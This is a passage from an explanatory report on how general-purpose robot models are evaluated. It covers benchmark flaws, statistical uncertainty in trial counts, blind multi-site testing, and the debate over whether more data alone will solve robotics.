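All of this is evidence about general training only if the models weren't also trained on robot data. Their training data probably includes some by accident, since many robot datasets, papers and simulators are public. Deliberate training on such data would be a stronger objection, and outsiders can't inspect what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models' progress in robotics was "not the result of a concerted effort", but this predates the models that now lead the rankings. Playground believes that AI companies have since begun to fine-tune their models for robots. Its argument starts from the fact that language models control robots largely by writing code, so their robot skill should rise with their coding skill. Across 21 models, the robot and coding rankings have a correlation of 0.81.

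The newest leaders are well above the trend. In Playground's index, a model with rating $R_A$ has odds of outscoring a model with rating $R_B$ of

$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2's rating is 190 points higher than predicted, which multiplies its odds by about three. Better coding doesn't explain these gaps. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by only 7, but the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by 70 points.

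This is suggestive, but Playground acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause. Training on 3D modelling or computer use could also improve a model's sense of space without raising its coding scores. The trend is based on models released before October, including the first GPT-6 Astra. Those models are the better evidence that general training can produce skill at controlling robots.

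But GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading policy's odds over the next three months. If AI companies fine-tuned their latest models for robots, some of that improvement may have come from robot data.

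## How can anyone tell whether a robot model generalises?

Developers decide which data to collect and which designs to keep by testing their models, so a misleading test can lead them to collect the wrong data or keep the wrong designs. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. They trained π0.5 further on a simulated task of picking up an item and putting it in a basket. After this training, its score on the standard test was still 100%, but its success rate with the item moved a few centimetres had fallen from 93.3% to 34.7%. A team that ran only the standard test would have thought the training did no harm.

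A scaling curve can mislead in the same way if it tracks the wrong quantity. At Sunday, for example, prediction error did not distinguish a good laundry model from a poor one.

### Tests that nearly repeat the training

LIBERO, from 2023, is the most widely used benchmark for these models. A simulated arm does 40 short tasks, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Scores are now so high that the benchmark barely separates models. The six models compared in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%.

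These scores are weak evidence of generalisation. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tests use the same instructions, objects and scenes as the training demonstrations, with the objects shifted slightly. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten tasks about picking up a named object, the named object is in the same position at all 50 test starts.

Jiang and colleagues built a network of about 90 million parameters that receives a code for each task instead of an instruction, and they didn't pretrain it on robot data. It still scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four groups of LIBERO tasks. A more capable model would score well too, so we can't use a high LIBERO score to tell the two kinds of model apart.

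Zhou and colleagues made small changes to the familiar tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movements as before. On one group of tasks, moving the objects cut the success rates of π0 and an older VLA called OpenVLA from over 90% to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time.

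Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven things separately. The table gives their results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Extra objects, or the target moved | 77.1% | 70.4% |
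| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% |

Both models performed fairly well with a new background, which doesn't change the correct movements. They performed worst when the arm started in a different pose, as a household robot's arm would nearly every time.

More varied training data helped with some of these changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings from varied scenes, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The team made the recordings with the same software as the tests, so the gains show that a model can learn to handle changes its developers anticipated, but are weaker evidence that it can handle changes they didn't.

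Newer models lose less of their success rate between standard LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% and 82.5%, and *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports 98.1% and 73.0%. The three models are within a point of each other on LIBERO but almost 15 points apart on LIBERO-Plus, although the papers don't all average their results in the same way. New starting poses still cause problems for some models. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded 94.9% of the time under new lighting but 60.8% from new poses, while *ΔWAM* reached 96.2% from new poses.

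### Faults and settings that change the score

Ide and colleagues found that LIBERO-Plus's software had added stray settings to 84.7% of the instructions, so a robot might receive a request to put soup in a basket followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". When they removed the extra text, a small VLA called SmolVLA-LP rose from 7.3% to 59.0% on the object tasks, moving from 36.5 points behind π0 to 12.4 points ahead. The correction changed scores by at most 8.2 points for eight of the ten models they tested, so the fault matters mainly for comparisons that include the SmolVLA models.

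The evidence that VLAs ignore language also needs qualifying. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the object tasks without instructions as with them, probably because the scene alone identified the task. Ide and colleagues used ten tasks that share one scene, and replaced each task's instruction with the instruction for a different task. Every model they tried completed the requested task in at least 75.8% of trials and never did the original one. These instructions were all familiar, but the models clearly used them when the scene didn't identify the task.

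Moving an object can make a task impossible, so Ide and colleagues kept only positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. On the standard test, π0.5 scored 98.2% and a model called X-VLA scored 97.8%. With the objects moved, π0.5 scored 89.5% and X-VLA scored 22.1%.

Even π0.5's 89.5% depended on how many movements the robot carried out before it took in new images. It achieved that score with ten movements, but the same network scored 40.2% with the default of 50. Fewer movements aren't always better, though. On another simulated arm, X-VLA never succeeded with five movements between images and succeeded 94% of the time with 30. A published success rate therefore means little unless the developers also report where the objects were, exactly what instruction the model received and how often it took in new images.

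Developers who choose their own training data can also collect data that closely resembles the test. SimplerEnv is a simulated benchmark for models trained on real robots, and a good score suggests that a model can transfer from real robots to simulation only if it wasn't trained on data from the simulator. X-VLA, with 900 million parameters, succeeded in 92 of 96 trials. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate 22-million-parameter network for each task on 120 demonstrations recorded in the simulator, and these networks succeeded in 91 of 96. Comparing the two scores requires knowing how closely each model's training data resembled the test.

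### How much can 20 trials show?

A robot's success rate in a test is only an estimate of its true rate. The Wilson interval is a common way to express the uncertainty. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z=1.96$, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. GPT-6 Astra's 19 successes in 20 attempts with the block and bowl give an interval from 76% to 99%. That range runs from almost one failure in four attempts to one in a hundred. Figure's 237 successes in 420 trials give a much narrower interval, from 52% to 61%.

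That second interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent. Figure ran its 420 trials in 30 homes, or 14 per home on average. A robot that fails in one home will often fail there again for the same reason, and the later failures add little information about other homes. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

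Here $m$ is the number of trials per home, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes within a home are. $\rho$ is 0 if trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. The table shows what different values of $\rho$ would mean for Figure's result.

| $\rho$ | Effective trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
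| 0.2 | 117 | 47% to 65% |
| 1 | 30 | 39% to 72% |

One trial in each of 420 homes would be far more informative, though far more expensive. Lin and colleagues similarly found that training data from new places helped more than repeated demonstrations in old ones. No interval covers homes unlike those sampled, such as small flats in Tokyo if all the test homes were in California.

Uncertainty matters most when the differences are small. Pretraining raised Figure's success rate from 8% to 56%, a gain too big to be luck. But when Jiang and colleagues checked papers that claimed to beat an earlier LIBERO record, they could prove a statistically significant gain from the published scores in only 19.8% of cases. Many of the other gains may be real, but proving it would usually take the result of every trial, and most papers publish only averages.

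### Partial credit and stopping the robot

The largest recent test of generalist robot models on real robots comes from Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*. In one part of it, they trained five VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each task and ran 25 trials per task. They reported success rates along with a progress score,

$$\text{progress}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{K}$$

where $N$ is the number of trials, $K$ is the number of criteria for the task and $s_i$ is how many of them the robot met in trial $i$.

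None of the five models completed any task on a humanoid robot, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Progress scores also show where a task goes wrong. When asked to close a laptop, π0.5 got the lid nearly shut in all 25 trials and fully shut in 17. Another model, MolmoAct2, got it nearly shut in 24 but fully shut in 7, so its developers know to work on the last push rather than the approach.

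Partial credit is less useful to an owner, because a robot that leaves the mug beside the coaster may still earn most of the points. The score also depends on how testers divide a task. If they add two checks for a successful grasp, every model that can grasp will appear to improve.

Testers also need a rule for when to step in. Nguyen and colleagues let testers stop a robot that might damage itself or its surroundings, and gave no credit for progress in those trials. They stopped testing NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task for safety after nine trials and counted the remaining 16 as failures. This rule is stricter than the one in the original π0.5 tests, which left out some cancelled trials. But it gives the same zero to a robot that never moved and one that was about to pull the microwave off the counter, so testers would have to count dangerous behaviour separately to show the difference.

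### Blind tests in many places

Developers who choose the tasks and do the scoring may unintentionally favour their own model, for example by putting a cup where that model usually succeeds. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to prevent this. Testers at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own places, objects and instructions. For each task, a central server picked two policies at random without revealing which they were. The tester ran both from the same arrangement of objects, scored each from 0 to 100, recorded which was better and explained why.

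The team collected 612 of these comparisons between seven policies. As a check, testers also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The pairwise results matched the ranking from all these runs more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the pairwise ranking and the full ranking used the same tasks. It is good evidence that a short list of tasks can put models in the wrong order, but not that testers at universities choose the tasks a household would.

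This design can't isolate causes. If a policy loses in a dim office with a cluttered desk, testers can't tell whether the light or the clutter was responsible, so Atreya and colleagues recommend controlled tests as well. They also note that a dishonest tester could distort the results. Rankings are also only relative, so the top policy may still perform poorly.

RoboColosseum addresses that last problem by combining blind comparisons with success rates. Between September and October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models on up to four kinds of robot. To allow for some tasks being harder than others, Nguyen and colleagues modelled the chance that policy $p$ succeeds at task $t$ as

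$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_t)}}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's ability and $\beta_t$ is the task's difficulty. If both policies fail, a simple ranking records a tie, whereas this model also treats the result as a sign that the task is hard.

No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the team's six task categories, which included opening things and handling cloth. On tasks that testers rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, 30.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Testers recorded these ratings along with the results, so watching a robot fail may have led them to rate a task as harder.

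After extra training on 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time on five tasks with a Franka arm, the best of the five VLAs. In the open tests on the same type of arm, it ranked last of the five. The two sets of tests used different tasks and different versions of the model, and five models are too few for firm conclusions about rankings. Still, the team recorded the demonstrations at the test site, so the 84% measures how well π0.5 learns a task in a known place and is a poor guide to what it would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

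Rankings also depended on where the tests took place. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites in half at random and ranked the models separately in each half. For two of the robots, both halves ranked about 85% of model pairs in the same order. For a cheap arm called SO-101, the figure was only 59%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

### Can robots test themselves?

Tests on real robots are slow partly because someone has to put everything back after each trial. At NVIDIA, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) removed that step in *ScaleEvals*. A vision-language model writes a task that suits the objects on the table and lists yes-or-no checks, such as whether the marker ended up in the cup. The robot attempts the task, a second vision-language model grades the video, and the next task starts with the objects wherever the robot left them.

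Each robot completed 23 trials an hour, compared with about 15 with manual resets, and the human work per 100 trials fell from four hours to five minutes. The automatic ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from a conventional test, but this was based on only five policies, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.34 to nearly 1. The team also used the data to predict how three policies would rank on each of ten new instructions and got the full order right for nine, which is a stronger result.

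The success rates themselves differed between the two tests. The best policy, DreamZero, succeeded 13.1% of the time in the automatic test and 31.6% in the conventional one, which used different tasks. The grader's results matched people's judgements on 90.7% of checks, but about a third of the steps it marked as complete were not. Correcting its mistakes in a sample did not change the policies' ranking, so the grader seems accurate enough for ranking models but not for deciding whether one is ready for a home.

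ScaleEvals also leaves out much housework, including pouring liquids, folding and anything that takes two hands. The team kept five to seven objects on the table behind acrylic barriers. Sandhu and colleagues recommend using it to screen models before people run controlled tests.

### How far can a simulator stand in for a home?

Simulators can run thousands of trials from identical starting points, but it is hard to know whether the scores apply to real robots. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator designed with this problem in mind. The company adjusted its simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres when given the same commands. It recorded the training data in a virtual green-screen booth and tested the policies in other scenes, varying the lighting, objects, instructions and, for some tasks, the table height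 and gripper.

The benchmark has 44 tasks. The best of four policies succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those in training and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. A test without unfamiliar conditions would not have shown that drop.

X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data, so the simulated scores account for about 71% (0.84²) of the variation in the real ones. The comparison seems to cover a single model. If so, it indicates that tasks that are hard in the simulator tend to be hard in reality, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator ranks different models correctly. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the simulated scores are at the right level, since a simulator that doubled every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

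### Rare accidents and months of use

None of these tests is large enough to rule out rare accidents. If a robot has an accident in a share $p$ of its chores, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent chores is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the accident rate of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A robot that completed 420 chores without breaking anything could therefore still break something as often as once in every 140 chores. At five chores a day, that would be 13 breakages a year. To bring the limit down to one a year, testers would need about 5,500 chores without an accident. That is nearly as many as all the comparisons in RoboColosseum, and it would cover just one version of one model. If the developers then updated the model, the old trials would no longer be reliable evidence of how often it breaks things.

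Precautions during testing also remove some of the situations where accidents happen. Atreya and colleagues had a trained tester try each new policy before sending it to the other sites, and ScaleEvals limits the robot's speed and force. Both precautions are sensible, but testers learn little about what an unsupervised robot would do near a toddler or a hot pan. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so testers would have to decide in advance which kinds of harm to look for.

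Long use brings other problems, such as worn gripper pads, a camera knocked out of line, or the owner's new sofa. ScaleEvals comes closest to continuous use, because each task starts from the mess left by the last one, but its tasks have time limits of 30 seconds to two minutes. To measure how well a robot keeps working in a home, a company would have to leave it there for months, keep the model unchanged or log every update, and record every breakage and every time someone helped.

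## Could more data alone still close the gap?

Engineers have made robots more capable by adding subtask labels, written notes and descriptions of a robot's joints. Roboticists who expect scale to be enough can accept these results and still predict that the additions will become unnecessary. In their view, hand-made structure helps while data and computation are scarce, but larger models later learn to do without it.

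### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for this view comes from the history of AI in general. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees a pattern in 70 years of research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computation.

In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching a huge number of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go programs beat top human players about 20 years later, after they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built around phonemes and the shape of the vocal tract.

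Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. He also thinks the world is too complex to describe by hand, and he lists space, objects and symmetries among the things we should stop building in to our systems. If an engineer wrote a rule that a robot must open the fridge before putting the milk away, the robot would be able to do that chore sooner. But a system that learned such rules from experience could learn thousands that nobody had thought to write down.

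Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" only partly applies to robots, because it is about computation, not data. A Go program can generate more training games with more computation, but a robot practicing on real towels gets data only as fast as it can fold them, however fast its chips are. Simulators remove that limit, but only for tasks they reproduce accurately.

Sutton also wants systems that make their own discoveries instead of storing ours. Millions of hours of recordings of people making beds also store human knowledge, so a robot that learns by practising, as in RECAP, is closer to what he recommends. The winning methods also kept some structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image.

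### A crutch that robots may outgrow

About 99% of GEN-1's parameters started from random values, whereas most VLAs start from a vision-language model. Generalist (2026) calls vision-language training a "helpful crutch" and argues that developers brought it into robotics largely because they had too little physical data. The company has more than half a million hours of recordings and thinks it no longer needs that training. It sees growing evidence that training from scratch always works better when there is enough data and computation.

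Generalist also has a reason to discount the failures of smaller models. It saw learning stall in robot models with around a billion parameters, whereas language researchers had seen the same thing at about 10 million. The company connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and dexterity, which people find effortless, take more computation than abstract reasoning. If physical common sense appears only above some size, a small model's failure is weak evidence about a large one. But anyone can say that about any failed model, so the argument is weak without a prediction of where the threshold lies.

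Helix 2.5 also started from random weights, so two companies have now built capable robots without web pretraining. Neither has published a test of the crutch idea, which would compare a model trained from scratch with one pretrained on web data, using the same physical recordings for both.

Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch, but it did not rely on data alone. It writes that it designed every aspect of the model's architecture, training and operation for physical work, and that it has spent over a year combining ideas from VLAs and world models. It objects to components that others designed for another purpose.

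In its Index announcement, Figure writes that its AI, like every learned system, improves with data, and calls this the central finding of the past decade of AI research. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training Helix, but that the company describes Helix 2.5 as first evidence and says general-purpose humanoids remain an unsolved problem.

### The debate in Atlanta

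In May 2025, ICRA, the largest robotics research conference, ended with a public debate on whether data will solve robotics. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, and Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT, argued for data. Aude Billard of EPFL, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models and built-in knowledge. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presented the arguments in *Science Robotics* that August.

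The organisers assigned each speaker a side. Grassmann (2025) writes in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that each speaker had three minutes to defend an extreme position before moving towards a personal view, and that all six respect hybrid approaches. The speeches are therefore a better guide to the arguments than to what the speakers believe.

Tedrake had the most direct evidence that more data helps. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, he showed a two-armed robot with simple grippers that had learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Recovery matters because small mistakes compound in imitation learning, and this result counts against the idea that it always needs a separate mechanism.

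Rus spoke on the side of data, but she also wanted different sensors and a different network design. She argued that equations work well for simple, constrained tasks but can't capture folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Her laboratory records volunteers' gaze, fingertip pressure and joint movements while they cook, which is far more than a video contains. She doubted that the network designs behind language models suit robots, and preferred ones that need less data.

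Garg's argument was about the research field. Robotics has split into communities that each use their own methods, and he thinks data gives them a common base. He also thinks researchers will need a long period of experiments before they can return to theory.

On the other side, Billard said that data is necessary but insufficient. She argued that students need good examples rather than more of them, and that a new example matters only for the information it adds. The experiments by Lin and colleagues support her, since thousands of extra demonstrations in the same rooms barely helped. But that result is as much a reason to choose data carefully as to build models by hand.

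Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, which leaves open how much of each a robot needs. She warned that systems without models may work for a while and then fail suddenly. Park objected to the energy large models use and to the tedium of collecting demonstrations. His more serious point was that a system that handles more than 99% of situations can still cause a catastrophe in the rare ones it doesn't handle.

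Park's point is hard to answer with current evidence, because no published test of a household robot is large enough to rule out rare accidents. But it doesn't automatically favour hand-built models, which can also be wrong. For example, a planner that assumes every object is rigid will model towels incorrectly.

The data and modeling approaches are hard to separate, as an audience question about synthetic data showed. Such data usually comes from a simulator, which engineers build from the equations of physics, so a policy trained on it owes its success to both the data and a hand-built model.

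### Where the 100,000 years comes from

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, moderated the debate and published his own estimate of how far behind robots are. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to perform surgery or serve as butlers within a few years.

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and pictures used to train large vision-language models. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would finish about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years.

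He compares this with robot data that combines video with motor commands. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. If developers kept adding about one year of data per year, a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years to collect.

The figure is rough. In an interview quoted in *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs*, Goldberg describes estimating how much text exists on the internet, which differs from the amount of text and pictures used in training. But even an exact figure would not show how much data robots need, for several reasons.

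Developers trained language models on the text they had, but the models may have needed less. Hours are also a poor unit for comparing text with robot data. A minute of reading covers 250 words, while a minute of robot data can contain thousands of images and motor commands, most of them nearly identical to the previous ones. Children can put toys in a basket after five years of life, and they learn to talk without reading trillions of words. They inherit a great deal from evolution, but the comparison suggests that the 100,000-year gap partly reflects how inefficiently today's networks learn.

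The estimate could also be too low. Any computer can use the same text, but data recorded with one robot hand may be of little use to a different one. Robots may also need more practice than language models because physical mistakes, such as gripping a glass badly, do more damage than clumsy sentences.

The other half of the comparison is already out of date. Generalist's half a million hours come to about 57 years, though people, not robots, made the movements. Even in 2025, Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, had 22 years of recordings from robots that sort packages. He evidently left these out because they cover a narrow task, so the gap is partly in variety, which a count of years doesn't measure. Goldberg and Euchner repeated the argument in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (January 2026).

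### The same sum at Figure's rate

When Figure launched Index publicly, which 凤凰网's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) dates to 26 August, its contributors were uploading 30 minutes of video every second. By 17 September the company put the rate at about 35 minutes. Over a day, that comes to

$$35\ \tfrac{\text{min}}{\text{s}}\times 86{,}400\ \text{s}=3{,}024{,}000\ \text{min}=50{,}400\ \text{hours}$$

Thirty-five minutes is 2,100 seconds, so Index gains 2,100 years of recordings in each calendar year. At a constant rate, 100,000 years of recordings would take

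$$\frac{100{,}000}{2{,}100}\approx 48\ \text{years}$$

That is about 2,000 times faster than Goldberg's estimate, and the rate may keep rising. If it doubled smoothly every year, the time $t$ in years would follow from

$$\int_0^t 2{,}100\cdot 2^{s}\,ds=\frac{2{,}100\,(2^{t}-1)}{\ln 2}=100{,}000$$

which gives a $t$ of about 5.1.

| Collection rate | Time to record 100,000 years of activity |
|---|---|
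| 30 minutes per second, as in August 2026 | 56 years |
| 35 minutes per second, as in September 2026 | 48 years |
| 35 minutes per second, doubling every year | About 5 years |
| 100 times the August rate, which Figure says it is on a path to | Under 7 months |

The last row would be expensive to reach. In August, Index had about 44,000 weekly users, who each uploaded around seven hours of video a week on average. A hundredfold increase would take 4.4 million people filming as much each. They would produce about 1.6 billion hours a year. Spending a billion dollars on that video would pay them 63 cents an hour and leave nothing for computation. Figure has committed more than a billion dollars over twelve months to data and computation together, so it would need more money, much cheaper video, or more time to reach that rate.

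Repeated footage makes the actual time longer. If the same 44,000 people kept filming for a year, each would contribute about 360 hours, mostly from one home or workplace. Index contains 116 different environments per 1,000 hours, but the next 1,000 hours may include some of the same kitchens, so the number of environments can't be assumed to grow in proportion to the hours. New places come mainly from new contributors. Figure also lets customers book a contributor to do chores in their homes, which should help. Figure measures the upload rate before filtering and hasn't published how much video it discards.

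Differences between bodies matter at least as much. The recordings show people, and Goldberg's target was data with robot motor commands. A more complete formula for the time is

$$t=\frac{D}{r\,u\,k}$$

Here $D$ is the years of robot data needed, $r$ is the 2,100 years of video recorded per year, $u$ is the share of that video that adds something new, and $k$ is the value of an hour of it relative to an hour of robot data. Only $r$ is public. If half the video is new and each hour is worth six minutes of robot data, the 48 years become about 950. If instead all the video is new and as good as robot data, and robots need only a hundredth of Goldberg's figure, Index will have enough in under six months.

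The value of $k$ probably isn't fixed either. Figure's *Project Go-Big* argues that humanoids can learn directly from everyday video because they see and move much as people do. If so, an hour of video is worth more to a humanoid than to an arm bolted to a table. Its value may also depend on the model's earlier training, since Physical Intelligence found that human videos helped more after more varied robot pretraining. Even with both effects, the video still lacks touch signals.

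### Robots that earn their own data

Goldberg doubts that the usual substitutes for robot data will be enough. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of his target, but considers it extremely hard to recover precise finger movements from flat images. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but he argues that tiny errors in friction and contact make it unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

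He proposes collecting data from robots that already do useful work. General-purpose robots don't exist yet, so he would start with jobs where the objects vary but the place and the task change little. Engineers would combine learned networks with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules built on geometry and physics that people can test and repair one at a time. They would use the data these robots record at work to improve them, then extend them to neighbouring tasks.

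Goldberg's examples are Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's package sorters. When Ambi's machines drop a package, which happens a few times an hour, a person helps. In four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or 200,000 hours according to MIT LIDS. Ambi used the data to help develop a different skill, stacking packages.

Data of this kind avoids several problems with video because it includes the motor commands, it shows what happens when a grasp fails, and customers pay for the work that produces it. But 22 years of data in four years is 5.5 years of data per year, and Index collects nearly 400 times as much annually. It is also unclear how many steps it would take to get from stacking parcels to loading a dishwasher. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in the answer, though the company also gives him data to report.

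The title of Goldberg's essay overstates his disagreement with Sutton. Goldberg accepts that general learning methods will eventually overtake engineering and produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that investors and the public will wait that long. He sees engineering as the quickest way to get the data those methods need.

The blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* reaches a similar position. Its author, who used to favour planning software, left the ICRA debate convinced that data will solve robotics "eventually". One reason is that a kit with four robot arms now sells for roughly what a single research arm used to cost. But the author also predicts that data collected by people will reach its limits, and that robots will then have to improve by collecting their own.

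### Four missing components

Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, deny that the main problem is a shortage of data. Homes and factories are full of physical activity, but recordings of it rarely include the robot actions, forces, goals or measures of success that a policy learns from. They call larger policies, more demonstrations and better simulators necessary but incomplete, and propose four components to turn ordinary activity into something robots can use:

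1. **A physical data engine** labels raw recordings. Suppose a person in a sensor suit puts a cup on a tray. The engine has to line up the video, the motion readings and a spike in the touch signal, and infer that all of them mark the moment the hand met the cup.
2. **Retargeting** finds a way for a particular robot to have the same effect on the cup, even if its hand has to move differently.
3. **A physics-grounded world model** predicts what the robot's action would do, such as whether the cup will tip over when the gripper lets go.
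4. **A deployment loop** judges each result against the task and decides what to correct. A cup resting on a table is a success if the instruction was to put it down and a failure if it was to pick it up.

For retargeting, Karcini and colleagues give a condition that, in simplified notation, is

$$\Delta_g(s,a)\approx\Delta_g(s,u)$$

The objects start in state $s$, the person's action is $u$, and the robot's action is $a$. $\Delta_g$ is the change in the objects that matters for the goal $g$. If the goal is to open a drawer, $\Delta_g$ is how far the drawer moves. A person might hook the drawer open with one finger, while a robot with a parallel gripper could pinch the handle and pull.

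The deployment loop also needs a way to identify which component failed. If the cup fell because the world model predicted the grip incorrectly, retraining the policy on more cups would not fix the world model.

The position paper by Karcini and colleagues has no experiments, and several of its contributors work at a robotics company, Motoniq.ai. It explains well what video lacks, but it doesn't show that engineers must build each component separately. Physical Intelligence got useful transfer by treating a person's hand positions as robot actions, with no special retargeting, and RECAP already uses a learned estimate of progress to judge a robot's attempts. Large models may learn part of what Karcini and colleagues want to add. But Helix 2.5 still needed further training on each chore after learning from Index.

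### Different facts and different meanings of scale

Experiments can settle some of this disagreement. Goldberg wrote in 2025 that movements recovered from video were too noisy for reliable robot learning. Helix 2.5 improved after pretraining on human video, which is good evidence that he was too pessimistic about household chores. However, he was discussing internet videos, while Figure's contributors film from their own viewpoint specifically to train robots. Neither bed-making nor tidying toys tests the sub-millimetre contact that worried him most.

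Nobody has measured whether failures keep falling at the same rate once only rare ones remain. Figure expects more data to keep helping, while Park expects the last fraction of a percent to need something else. Figure's scaling law can't be used to tell which is right, because it predicts movement error and not whether the robot finishes its chores.

Other disagreements arise because people use "scale" to mean different things. Sutton means computation that a program can use for search or for learning from its own experience. Generalist means larger models and more recordings of physical work, and Figure mainly means more hours of varied human activity. When Karcini and colleagues say that scaling is incomplete, they mean scaling up policies trained on data already prepared for robots.

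Figure's data pipeline shows how much the answer depends on the definition of "more data alone". The pipeline removes near-duplicates, rebalances the tasks, screens the videos for quality and fraud, and adds captions at several levels of detail. Figure presents this as part of scaling up its data, but Karcini and colleagues would recognise an early form of their data engine, so Figure's success could count as evidence for either side.

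A better test would add one component at a time, such as web pretraining or subtask labels. Researchers could train models with and without it on increasing amounts of physical data, then count the chores each model finishes in new homes. The Toyota study found that codes inferred from video helped less as data from the target robot grew. If the advantage of web pretraining shrank in the same way, Generalist would be right to call it a crutch. If the advantage stayed the same across a hundredfold increase in data, developers would have good reason to keep web pretraining.
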